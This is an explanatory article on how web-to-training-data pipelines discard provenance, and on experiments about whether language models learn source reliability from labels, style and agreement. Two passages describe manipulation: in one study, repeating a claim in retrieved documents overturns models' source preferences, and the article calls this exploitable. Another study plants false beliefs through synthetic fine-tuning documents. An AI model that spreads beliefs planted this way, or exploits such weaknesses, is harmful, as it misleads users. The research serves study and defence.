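# Provenance loss as AI-written text fills the web

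## What provenance is and how a web page becomes training data

Provenance is the record of who or what produced a text, who published it, when, and from which sources. Historians and archivists use such records to decide how far to trust a document. They now also matter to the builders of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn mostly from web pages, and the usual way of turning them into training data discards most of the evidence of where the text came from. A growing share of those pages is also machine-written, meaning that a language model generated or substantially edited the text, often without readers being told.

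Provenance has five parts. The author is the person or system that composed the words, and the publisher is the organisation or site that made them public. The third part is the date, and a web page can have several: when someone wrote it, published it and last revised it, and when a program copied it. The method of production is whether a person wrote the text, a model generated it, or one of them reworked the other's draft. The chain of sources is the trail of documents and people from which the author took the claims. Knowing one part is not always enough to infer another. An agency report that forty newspapers reprint has one author and forty publishers, and an essay that a model translated has a human author but a partly automatic method of production.

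### Origin and truth

Where a text came from and whether it is true are separate questions. An unsigned page written by a language model might state that water boils at roughly 93°C at an altitude of 2,000 metres, which is correct whoever wrote it. Now take a signed column in a dated issue of an established magazine, which tells readers that astronauts on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The column has nearly complete provenance, but the claim is false.

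Provenance still helps in judging whether a text is true, because sources have track records. If a medical journal has been right far more often than an anonymous forum, the journal's name on a new page is evidence, though not proof, that the page is right. The name is a reliability signal, meaning a feature of a text or its surroundings that correlates with the text being correct. Some reliability signals, such as agreement with other texts, don't require a record of origin.

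### What the crawler stores

Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007, maintains a free archive of more than 300 billion web pages. Many training sets start from this archive, though some AI companies run their own crawlers (programs that fetch web pages in bulk). According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the latest crawl took two weeks and collected 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, including 767.9 million addresses new to the archive.

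*US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) is a good example of a page to follow. The article, from the trade publication Press Gazette, reports a demand by American digital news publishers. Its HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page, holds a good deal of provenance. Meta tags, which browsers do not display, give the author's name, the publication, and the time of publication to the second (09:17:17 UTC on 9 June 2026). A "generator" tag names only the publishing software, WordPress. None of these tags records how the text was produced.

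Suppose Common Crawl fetched this page during its July 2026 crawl, which ran from 7 to 25 July. The archive would then hold the page in three forms. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) and *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (Common Crawl, 2024) describe these forms. The sizes below are from the November 2026 crawl.

| File type | Evidence of origin in the file | Compressed size |
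|---|---|---|
| WARC | The full HTML, with byline, meta tags and links; the URL; the server's headers; the time of the fetch | 87.78 TiB |
| WAT | Title, meta tags, links and headers, without the article text | 14.26 TiB |
| WET | The URL, the time of the fetch, and whatever stands in the plain text | 6.03 TiB |

The WET files are about 7% of the size of the WARC files. Most of the difference is code and layout, but it also includes the meta tags and links. The archive's timestamp records when the crawler fetched a page, so it would date the Press Gazette article to July, and the June date would remain only inside the page. For an old page that the crawler finds late, the gap can be many years.

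### From stored page to training text

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents every step in making FineWeb, a training set that the AI company Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

The first step is to extract the text. Penedo and colleagues found that WET files kept too many menus and standard notices, so they returned to the full HTML and extracted the main text with Trafilatura, an open-source program. Trafilatura can also keep links and extract an article's title, author, date and site name. Its default settings leave out both links and metadata, according to an older edition of its manual, Trafilatura's *Core functions*. Whether this information is lost therefore depends on the settings chosen by whoever runs the program.

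Each FineWeb record has nine fields: the text, an identifier, the URL, the crawl date, the snapshot name, the path to the original archive file, and three that describe the text's language and length. There is no field for the author, the publisher, the publication date or how the text was produced. The URL of the Press Gazette article would still identify its publisher, but the byline would survive only if the extractor included it in the article text.

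Which provenance details reach the training data is partly a matter of luck. Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, a subset of FineWeb, includes a page of advice for parents from a 2013 crawl. The crawl-date field is empty, but the text opens with "No. 24; Updated March 2011" because the website printed that line at the top of the page.

Anyone can follow the archive path in each record back to the WARC file and read the page's byline, meta tags and links. Extraction therefore does no permanent damage as long as the archive keeps the file. If the archive deleted the American publishers' pages, as the publishers want, readers could no longer recover this information from it. Those pages are among the most likely to carry a named author and a date.

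Penedo and colleagues next removed addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, the only step in the pipeline that rejects a page because of its address. They then scored each page with a language classifier and kept those that scored at least 0.65 for English. Neither step alters the pages it keeps.

The quality filters are mostly rules about form. FineWeb's own rules discard a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if 10% or more of its characters sit in repeated lines, or if 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Penedo and colleagues picked these rules by training small models on filtered and unfiltered data and comparing the models' scores on standard tests. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four public pipelines, including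 FineWeb's, and found that they check a document's format but not whether its content is correct.

Formatting filters can also remove information about a text's origin by accident. C4, an older training set drawn from Common Crawl, keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. This rule deletes most headlines, as well as bylines that sit on their own line without final punctuation, such as "By Charlotte Tobitt". FineWeb's builders left the rule out because it would have removed around 30% of their tokens, not because they wanted to keep bylines. They did mask email addresses to protect privacy, which removes another way to trace an author.

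Some filters use a page's origin indirectly. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce the training data of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. They extracted 38 million web addresses from the English Wikipedia, fetched 300,000 of the pages, and trained a classifier to recognise pages like them. Wikipedia's editors had picked many of those pages as sources, so the training examples reflected human judgement about which sites to rely on. The classifier scores a page only on its individual words, and Weber and colleagues discarded every page that scored below 0.25. A page that nobody has ever cited therefore passes if its vocabulary is similar enough to that of the training examples.

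Removing duplicates does a different kind of harm. For each page, FineWeb's software computes 112 numerical fingerprints from its five-word sequences and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. When the pages have a similarity of *s*, any single fingerprint agrees with probability *s*, so the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

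The chance that two pages are matched as duplicates is 77% if they are 75% similar and 98.8% if they are 85% similar. The software keeps one page at random from each cluster of duplicates. If an agency report appears on forty sites, including the agency's own, the original has a one in forty chance of being kept. Otherwise the surviving URL belongs to a reprinter. The dataset also loses the number of copies, and so the evidence that thirty-nine other editors thought the report worth printing. FineWeb removes duplicates from each crawl separately, so the same article can return from a later crawl, perhaps under another publisher's address. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, the resulting model scored little better than one trained with the duplicates left in.

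Developers often mix the filtered web text with other collections. About 87% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the first RedPajama set came from Common Crawl, directly or through C4, and only 2% came from Wikipedia. At this stage the developers know exactly which collection each document belongs to, but preparing the text removes other information about its sources. The Wikipedia text that Weber and colleagues used had already lost its hyperlinks. The LLaMA recipe they followed cuts the bibliography from scientific papers, along with everything before the first section, which normally includes the authors' names. This removes the record of sources from the documents that had kept it most carefully. For Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, however, Weber and colleagues sorted the answers to each question by user votes, so an answer's position still reflects what readers thought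 of it.

The last step before training is tokenising, in which software splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. Normally only the text field is tokenised. The URL and crawl date stay in the data file unless a developer adds them to the text, as some researchers have done in experiments with source labels. Models also train on windows of limited length, which was 2,048 tokens in Penedo and colleagues' test models. An article of 5,000 tokens needs at least three windows, so even if the byline is still in the text, it is missing when the model trains on the closing paragraphs.

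### Three kinds of reliability signal

Labels outside the text, such as a domain name or a publisher's name in a meta tag, are the easiest reliability signals for a person to use, but a model in ordinary training receives almost none of them.

Because the model trains on the wording of a page, features of that wording survive nearly intact, such as spelling, technical vocabulary, hedges, and sources named in the sentence. A phrase like "according to the 2021 census" preserves part of the chain of sources after every hyperlink is gone.

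Links between texts and agreement among them are also signals. Extraction usually strips the links. Common Crawl publishes maps of them separately, and the one for June to August 2026 covers 235.0 million hosts and 3.1 billion links, but developers have to match these maps to the pages to use them. Agreement survives better because software that removes near-copies leaves texts that state the same fact in different words, and a model can learn from all of them. However, a reworded copy then looks the same as an independent account.

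### Why predicting words rewards these signals

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. This procedure includes no explicit measure of reliability, but reliability still affects the result, as a small example shows.

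Suppose half the pages in a training set come from careful writers and half from careless ones, and many pages contain a sentence beginning "The capital of Australia is". Careful writers finish it with "Canberra" 98% of the time and "Sydney" 2%, while careless writers use "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups does best by predicting the overall average, 84% "Canberra" and 16% "Sydney", and its average penalty is 0.634 bits. If the model can distinguish them, it predicts "Canberra" with 98% probability on careful pages and 70% on careless ones, and its average penalty falls to 0.511 bits.

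The saving of 0.123 bits is the mutual information between the next word and the signal. It is above zero whenever the signal changes the odds of the next word, given the rest of the text. The gain is tiny for one sentence, but a page with careless errors about capitals probably has careless errors in dates and quotations too, so the same signal lowers the penalty repeatedly across that page and millions like it. Training therefore rewards a model for picking up signs of reliability, even if nobody has labelled any page as reliable. Experiments are needed to show how far real models do this.

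This argument has two limits. First, the model predicts from left to right, so a signal helps only with the words that come after it. A publisher's name at the top of a page can improve every prediction below it, but a list of references at the foot comes too late to help with the text above. Second, training rewards the model for predicting what a given kind of page will contain, whether or not it is true. On a careless page, the model with the lowest penalty still gives "Sydney" a probability of 30%.

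## How models learn from labels that name the source

Ordinary web training sets carry almost no source labels, so researchers studying what models can learn from them have to add their own. Some have labeled invented facts, which lets them control how often each source is right. Others have put domain names in front of real web pages.

A short calculation shows what a label can add. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on controlling the text that models produce, considers a training set drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. If a model does not know which site a page comes from, it has to predict each word by averaging over both possibilities:

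p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

The sum is over the sources. A label that names the source removes the last factor, because the model no longer has to infer the source from the wording.

Having to guess the source makes a model's predictions less accurate, as the example about Australia's capital shows. Careful writers got the capital right 98% of the time and careless ones 70%, so at the top of an unlabelled page the model should give the right capital a probability of 84%. Suppose the same rates hold for other capitals. If the page then gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the chance that its writer is careful drops from 50% to about 6%, and the probability that the next capital is right falls to 72%. If the page gives Canberra instead, that probability rises only to 86%. With a label, the model could use 98% or 70% from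 the first word. A label therefore helps most near the start of a page, before the wording has revealed the source.

The writer also controls the wording. *Steerable by Design* points out that a few sentences in the style of Reddit can make a model more likely to predict Reddit text. The domain name in a crawl record is harder to fake, because the crawler records it.

### Random tags that mark true statements

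This calculation concerns the prediction of words on a labelled page. It takes an experiment to show whether a label also changes how much a model learns from the page and later uses to answer questions. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, ran one on Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They took the pretrained model and trained it further, a step known as fine-tuning, in two stages.

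The researchers used six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced most of the names with random aliases. Cleopatra might become "xyz", and a training document would contain a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen".

Other documents contained definitions, which linked an alias to a name. Each consisted of a tag, the alias and the name, in that order. The tag was a random string of six characters that represented a source. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates when every answer about abc fitted somebody else. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags, so the model could not have known in advance what any tag meant.

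In stage 1, the model trained on a mix of definitions and questions. To benefit from a definition, it had to connect the definition to questions in separate documents. It did this to some extent, answering new questions about an alias better when it had seen a reliable definition than when it had seen none. Unreliable definitions made its answers slightly worse.

Stage 2 contained only definitions, with new aliases for different people. Some definitions had the reliable tag and others the unreliable one, but this time all of them were correct. Since there were no questions, nothing in stage 2 rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. When later asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition about equally well, but it made more use of the content of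 those with the reliable tag.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. It is "meta-learning" because earlier training changed how the model learned from later documents, and "implicit" because nobody designed the training procedure to produce this effect. The difference was small on ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, although the model gave fewer correct answers overall on that test.

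Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. This is partly because the task requires background knowledge. A small model may not have learned that Socrates never lived in the UK, so it can't detect that a definition is wrong. The effect also appeared in larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. A much smaller model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed it weakly, so pretraining on ordinary language is not essential.

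#### When the tag is only mostly right

Real sources are rarely right or wrong every time, so the researchers varied α, the share of people for whom the tag correctly indicated whether the definition was true. At α = 1, the reliable tag always marked true definitions and the unreliable tag always marked false ones. At α = 0.5, the tags carried no information. The tags then had no effect, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether they agreed with the questions and answers. The difference in how much the model absorbed definitions with each tag grew as α rose.

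At α = 0.95, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false ones. Relying on a source's record would make more sense if the training data contained no other evidence about the claim. A model could therefore readily learn the errors of a source that is right 95% of the time, as well as false claims that anyone else manages to publish under that source's label.

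#### The tag that the model had never seen

One result does not fit this account. As a baseline, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave some of the stage 2 definitions a tag that had not appeared in stage 1. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better if the definition had carried this new tag than if it had carried the reliable one. The researchers could not explain why. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable tag.

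Stage 1 may have reduced how much the model learned from both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one. Whatever the cause, the experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The model learned more from a source with a good record than from one with a bad record, but it did not consistently learn less from a source with no record. Much anonymous text on the web comes from sources with no record.

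#### What the tag changes inside the model

There are two compatible explanations for the effect. One concerns the gradient, the small change to the parameters that training on a document would produce. Stage 1 may change the model so that the gradient from a reliable definition also improves its answers to questions about the same person. Before the model trained on the new definitions, the researchers found that the gradients of a definition and its matching questions pointed in more similar directions when the definition carried the reliable tag. The tag's effect also weakened as they increased the number of documents per update, which fits this explanation, but the model's overall accuracy fell too.

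The other explanation is that the model stores definitions differently according to their tags and learns to retrieve the reliable ones. To test this, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. While the model answered a question about an alias, the probes could not tell which tag had come with the alias's definition. They succeeded only in a variant where the alias came before the tag. In the main experiment, the model was therefore probably not looking up the source as it answered. The tag had affected what the model learned during training but left little trace of where the fact came from.

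*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a more abstract reading, in which the model infers a hypothesis about a source's reliability because it explains the rest of the training data. All these experiments used artificial datasets, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether the effect occurs with the data developers use to train real models.

### Useful text among junk

A label might also help a model prioritise what is worth memorising. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The researchers drew nearly all these facts at random, so they could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. Models trained on biographies alone stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about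 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

The researchers then diluted the useful biographies with junk. One eighth of the tokens came from biographies of the people whose facts they would test, and seven eighths came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average during training. The model could learn almost nothing about these other people, but it still had to process the text. The table compares how much the models retained from the useful biographies.

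| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Capacity for useful facts, compared with no junk and 100 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| 7/8 junk, no label | 100 | About 20 times lower |
| 7/8 junk, no label | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 7/8 junk, no label | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 7/8 junk, no label | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 7/8 junk, special token on useful documents | 100 | 2 times lower |
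| 7/8 junk, special token on useful documents | 300 | The same |
| 7/8 highly repetitive junk, no label | 100 | The same |

Every useful document began with the same special token. Although nobody told the model what the token meant, adding it cut the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

In the last row, the junk described only 1,000 people, over and over, and it did no harm, probably because a model soon learns everything in such text, which then takes up no more of its capacity. By this measure, a million machine-written pages that restate familiar facts would harm a model far less than a million pages full of new and useless details.

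Allen-Zhu and Li compare the special token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. In a footnote, they add that putting a special token on every piece of junk instead also works. They doubt this would be useful in practice, because junk comes from many different websites and has no common identifier. A mark shared by machine-written pages, such as a watermark, could serve as that identifier, but only if those pages were the junk.

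Unlike in the experiment with random tags, the junk biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment were as accurate about their invented subjects as the useful ones. They differed only in that each subject appeared less often. The special token therefore helped the model to memorise what recurred, but it could not have taught the model which statements were true.

### Web addresses as labels

Both experiments date from 2024 and used synthetic data. Researchers have since tested labels on real web text, mostly using the page's web address as the label because crawl-based datasets usually keep it.

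*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts the domain name at the top of each document, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org". This line is part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% of training uses plain text so that the model also works without labels. This final phase is necessary because a model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when given no label, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without labels.

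A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after 160 billion tokens, including the final phase. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the labels cut the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues found gains for models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three different training sets, though they had the resources for only one training run per setting.

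Replacing every domain name with a random string, so that pages from one site still shared a meaningless label, left the average at 56.7%. Short descriptions of each document's topic, written by another model, did almost as well at 56.6%. The labels helped by showing which pages belonged together, and the reputation attached to a name had no visible effect. This agrees with the earlier experiments, where a random string was also enough. The gain from a domain label is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned which publishers are reliable, because grouping pages by subject gives nearly the same benefit.

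#### Attempts to repeat and extend the result

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on text from FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb. They labelled the text with its full web address, leaving a random 10% unlabelled throughout training instead of saving the unlabelled text for the end. After 60 billion tokens, the labelled model matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

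This advantage depended on the form of the test. When the prompt contained five solved examples before the question, the fully trained labelled model averaged 47.8% and the ordinary one 46.7%. With the question alone, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Labels that gave a document's topic and format, or a quality score from 3 to 5, did not speed up training. Fan and colleagues also tried to reproduce MeCo's gain and could not. They suggest that differences in the dataset, model and testing software may be responsible.

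*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality score had failed because it was not precise enough. Given to one decimal place, the score sped up training about as much as the web address did. More detailed topic labels also helped, and a model trained with them matched the ordinary model's final score after 80 billion tokens. Combining the address with the precise quality score made learning faster at first but brought no lasting benefit.

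The researchers also tested parts of the address separately. "https://" alone did not improve test scores, although much of the model's attention went to it. The domain alone raised the average from 46.7% to 47.2%. The rest of the address, which often describes the topic, raised it only to 46.9%, and the full address raised it to 47.7%. The publisher's name alone would therefore have given only about half of the benefit.

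Two further results show that a model can recover some of what a label provides from the text itself. In one test, the researchers put the label at the end of the document and trained the model to predict it. A label in that position can't help with the text above it, but predicting it gives the model something extra to learn. The best of these labels reduced the training data needed by about 20%. In the other test, the researchers put the same five meaningless tokens in front of every document. These tokens carried no information about the source, yet the average still rose to 47.1%. The model had learned to attend to them differently depending on the quality of the document.

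#### When labels hurt

If a label always names the source, a model gets less training in inferring it from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this effect with artificial languages. Their grammars had five levels of rules and two possible sets of rules at each level, making 32 combinations. A label could name the rules in use at none, one, three or all five levels. In the labelled training sets, half the texts carried the label.

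After training, the researchers gave each model the opening of a text without a label and checked whether the model's continuation obeyed one of the possible grammars.

| Levels named by the training labels | Opening of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

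Given a five-token opening, the model trained with full labels never produced a grammatical text, while the model trained without labels did so 81% of the time. With longer openings the difference disappeared, and moderately detailed labels gave a small advantage. The average prediction loss was almost identical for all the models, so it did not reveal these differences.

The explanation follows from the formula at the start of this section. To continue an unlabelled text, a model has to infer the source from the opening and then predict what that source would write. Labels make the prediction easier to learn, but they give the model less practice at inferring the source. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this with probes. After five tokens, the probes could identify the grammar from the internal activity of a model trained without labels, but did no better than chance on models trained with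 detailed labels. A long opening makes the source easy to infer, so the lack of practice matters less. This may be why the web address helped Fan and colleagues' models only when the prompt included worked examples.

Training with labels looked more helpful in tests on real text. *Beyond URLs* tested whether probes could tell which of 13 Guardian journalists had written an article. The probes did best on models trained with web addresses or detailed topic labels, and worst on the ordinary model. They read the model's state after up to 100 tokens, by which point the grammar models had mostly caught up as well. Training with labels can therefore make a model better at recognising an author from a longer passage but worse at handling a very short one. Because most web pages arrive without a label, some unlabelled text in the training mix looks essential.

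#### Efficiency and truthfulness

These studies mostly measure how fast a model learns. Their tests cover school science, common sense, general knowledge and the completion of everyday passages. A higher average score means that the model has learned more from the same amount of text, but it does not show that the model is better at rejecting false claims.

One partial exception in MeCo's tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models that repeat common human misconceptions. The MeCo model scored 38.5% and the ordinary model 35.2%. However, an ordinary model trained on 50% more data scored 37.8%, so most of the improvement could come from faster learning in general.

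Labels strongly affect the kind of text a model produces. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses in front of test questions for the MeCo model. On a test of common-sense knowledge, the model scored 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, 53.6% with that of the anonymous message board 4chan, and 54.7% with no address. Some invented addresses, such as "factquizmaster.com", also helped. The model had learned to associate a given address with a kind of text, but it could not check whether the address was genuine.

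A model given the web address of a reputable source can still make false claims. Fan and colleagues asked one of their models to complete the phrase "Paris is known for", using a technique that amplifies the label's effect. When the label was the address of Medical Xpress, a medical news site, the model described Paris as the home of major discoveries, including insulin and X-rays. Insulin was discovered in Canada and X-rays in Germany. The label had pushed the model towards medical subjects and a confident tone.

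#### From experiments to released models

*The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures whether models discount untrustworthy sources, described the existing models trained with source labels as "small proofs of concept". Developers have since used the method in a much larger model, Step 3.5 Flash. According to its technical report (*Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026), the model trained on documents that began with a readable line giving the content type, language, subject area and source. At first the model also had to predict this line. Its developers later removed that requirement, assuming it had already learned to use the information.

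Labels are especially useful when the right answer depends on where or when a text was written. For example, "Who is the president?" has many correct answers, and a label helps a model keep them apart. Without one, even true text can mislead the model. *MAPLE* (2026) tested such labels on news articles from different countries and found that keeping the articles' origin during pretraining brought a modest but consistent benefit. The web address probably carried most of the information, since it can reveal both the country and the news outlet.

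### Source names when a model answers

A source's name can also appear in a model's prompt after training. Many systems search for documents and give them to a model along with the user's question. If two documents conflict, the source names attached to them may affect the answer.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and were released in 2024 and 2025. Each prompt contained one of 7,440 pairs of tables about an invented person, place or organisation. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because the facts were fictional and both versions were plausible, the models could not choose from memory.

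The researchers first recorded how likely each answer was when neither table named a source. They then added sources and measured how much the probabilities changed. The sources were invented too, including newspapers and government agencies in places that do not exist. A fictional newspaper has no track record for a model to have learned, so any preference had to come from the type of source.

All 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured a table with a named source over one without. Taken together, the models ranked government agencies highest, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media accounts at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When they were allowed to reply that the question had no answer, most still chose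 a side more than half the time.

Schuster and colleagues attribute this ranking to human preferences in the training data. Their explanation is plausible, since ordinary training text still contains sentences that name a source. But all 13 models were also trained to follow instructions after pretraining, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.

Repetition also overturned the ranking. The researchers set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from two social media accounts. Every model now favoured the social media version, and the average preference moved by 33.90 percentage points. The models might have been responding reasonably to agreement between two sources. To test this, the researchers put both account names above a single table, which kept two sources against one but removed the repeated text. The models went back to favouring the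 government, and the average shift was only 6.17 points.

In another version, the same account supplied the same table twice. This added no new source, yet the preference moved by 30.04 points and all the models again sided with social media. Most of the effect therefore came from repeated text, and very little from the number of independent sources. Anyone who can get several copies of a claim into a model's search results could exploit this weakness.

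Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers had more success when they trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the shift in the comparison between government and social media sources from 33.2 points to 7.2. The improvement carried over to these sources even though the training had used only newspapers and private individuals.

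The test was simpler than most real uses. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, and the facts came in tables, which kept writing style from affecting the choice. Deleting the second copy of a table would also have solved the problem in this test. Real search results are harder to clean up because copies often differ in wording, and a program that ignores their sources when removing duplicates may keep a social media post and delete the government page.

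## How models judge text by its style and by agreement with other text

Without a source label, a model can judge a page only by its wording and its agreement with the rest of the training data. The two signals are probably connected, because a model can learn to favour a style if text in that style has usually agreed with other text.

### Two versions of the same life

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave a model contradictory facts in different styles and checked which version it learned. They invented 1,000 people and made up two conflicting sets of facts about each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer.

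To compare newspapers with novels, the researchers gave each invented person ten biographies. Five were in the style of a newspaper and gave one set of facts, and five were in the style of a novel and gave a different set. One novel-style biography opened with "Once upon a time" before giving the date of birth. Because the people were invented and both sets of facts appeared equally often, neither earlier knowledge nor repetition could explain a preference for one set. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on these biographies for five passes.

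They then wrote pairs of short, plain statements, such as two sentences giving different birthdays for the same person. The preference score for style A over style B is the share of pairs in which the model gave the version from style A the higher probability:

Pr(A, B) = (1/N) Σ 1[p(s_A) > p(s_B)]

Here N is the number of pairs, s_A and s_B are the two statements in a pair, and 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 50% means no preference.

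| Comparison (score for the first style) | Average of all five facts | Birth date only | Employer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
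| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 45.8% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The model favoured the two formal styles over the two informal ones, with no clear preference within either group. The effect is modest, since even between newspapers and novels the model chose the novel's version more than a third of the time. Birth dates account for much of the effect. Without them, the average falls to 59.9% for newspapers over novels and to 55.7% for good spelling over poor.

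The plain test sentences might have favored newspapers by resembling newspaper text. Li and colleagues checked this by rewriting the sentences in the style of a novel, and newspapers still won 64.8% of the time. Only the average looks dependable, because the scores for individual facts changed a great deal. The preference on birth dates dropped from 80.1% to 57.0%, while the one on subjects of study rose from 63.7% to 83.5%.

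When the model was trained on one style at a time, so that no texts contradicted each other, it also learned facts faster from formal text (newspapers and scientific reports) than from informal text, and it ended with higher accuracy. Correctly spelled text had a similar advantage over misspelled text.

Other models had the same preferences to different degrees. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, but good spelling over poor only 53.3% of the time. Two Chinese models, tested in Chinese, favoured newspapers 57.2% and 60.1% of the time, and both favoured good spelling 58.8% of the time. Larger Pythia models favoured newspapers more strongly.

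GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, helped to write all the biographies. The models therefore favoured imitations of newspaper style, with no newspaper behind them.

### Why formal text has an advantage

Li and colleagues explain these results with their consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis. Facts in newspapers and scientific reports usually agree with other text in the training data, while facts in novels often do not. According to the hypothesis, a model learns which features are common in text that agrees with other text, and later gives more weight to text that has them.

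To test this, the researchers needed features that the model had not already encountered in training. They invented two groups of newspapers and began each biography with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, a biography from group A contradicted one from group B, and further biographies in a neutral style supported one side or the other. The others had only the two contradictory biographies. To choose between these, the model had to apply what it had learned about the two groups from the first set of people.

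When the neutral biographies supported both groups equally (5:5), the preference score stayed close to 50%. As the balance shifted towards group A, the model increasingly favoured group A's claims about people for whom it had no other evidence. This resembles the random-tag experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but here all the facts were invented, so neither group was more truthful, and group A's claims simply agreed with more of the other text.

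A harder version used a single fictional publication, "Global News", with volume numbers below 1,000 in one group and above 1,000 in the other. The model still developed a preference, although no particular word identified the group.

The model's internal representations separated the two groups when the newspaper's name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end, too late to help predict the facts.

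Li and colleagues then tried to change the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels. When equal numbers of neutral biographies agreed with each source (a 5:5 ratio), the preference disappeared and the score came close to 50%. When nine biographies agreed with the novel for every one that agreed with the newspaper, the model favoured novels. This reversal counts against the simpler explanation that ornate sentences make facts harder to learn, because the sentences were as ornate as before and only their agreement with other text had changed.

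The experiment shows that agreement can create or undo a preference during fine-tuning. It doesn't prove that the original preference arose this way in pretraining. Proving that would require pretraining a model on data in which, for example, newspapers routinely contradicted everything else, which Li and colleagues did not do because of the cost. They easily erased the preference, which suggests that later training can override it.

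### Surface credibility in a larger model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 machine-written documents supporting a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is about 350°F.

The researchers made several versions of the documents. One attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to believable but fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations. The model learned the false claim about equally well from all three. On some tests, it learned the claim less well when the researchers replaced technical vocabulary with everyday language, but this also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

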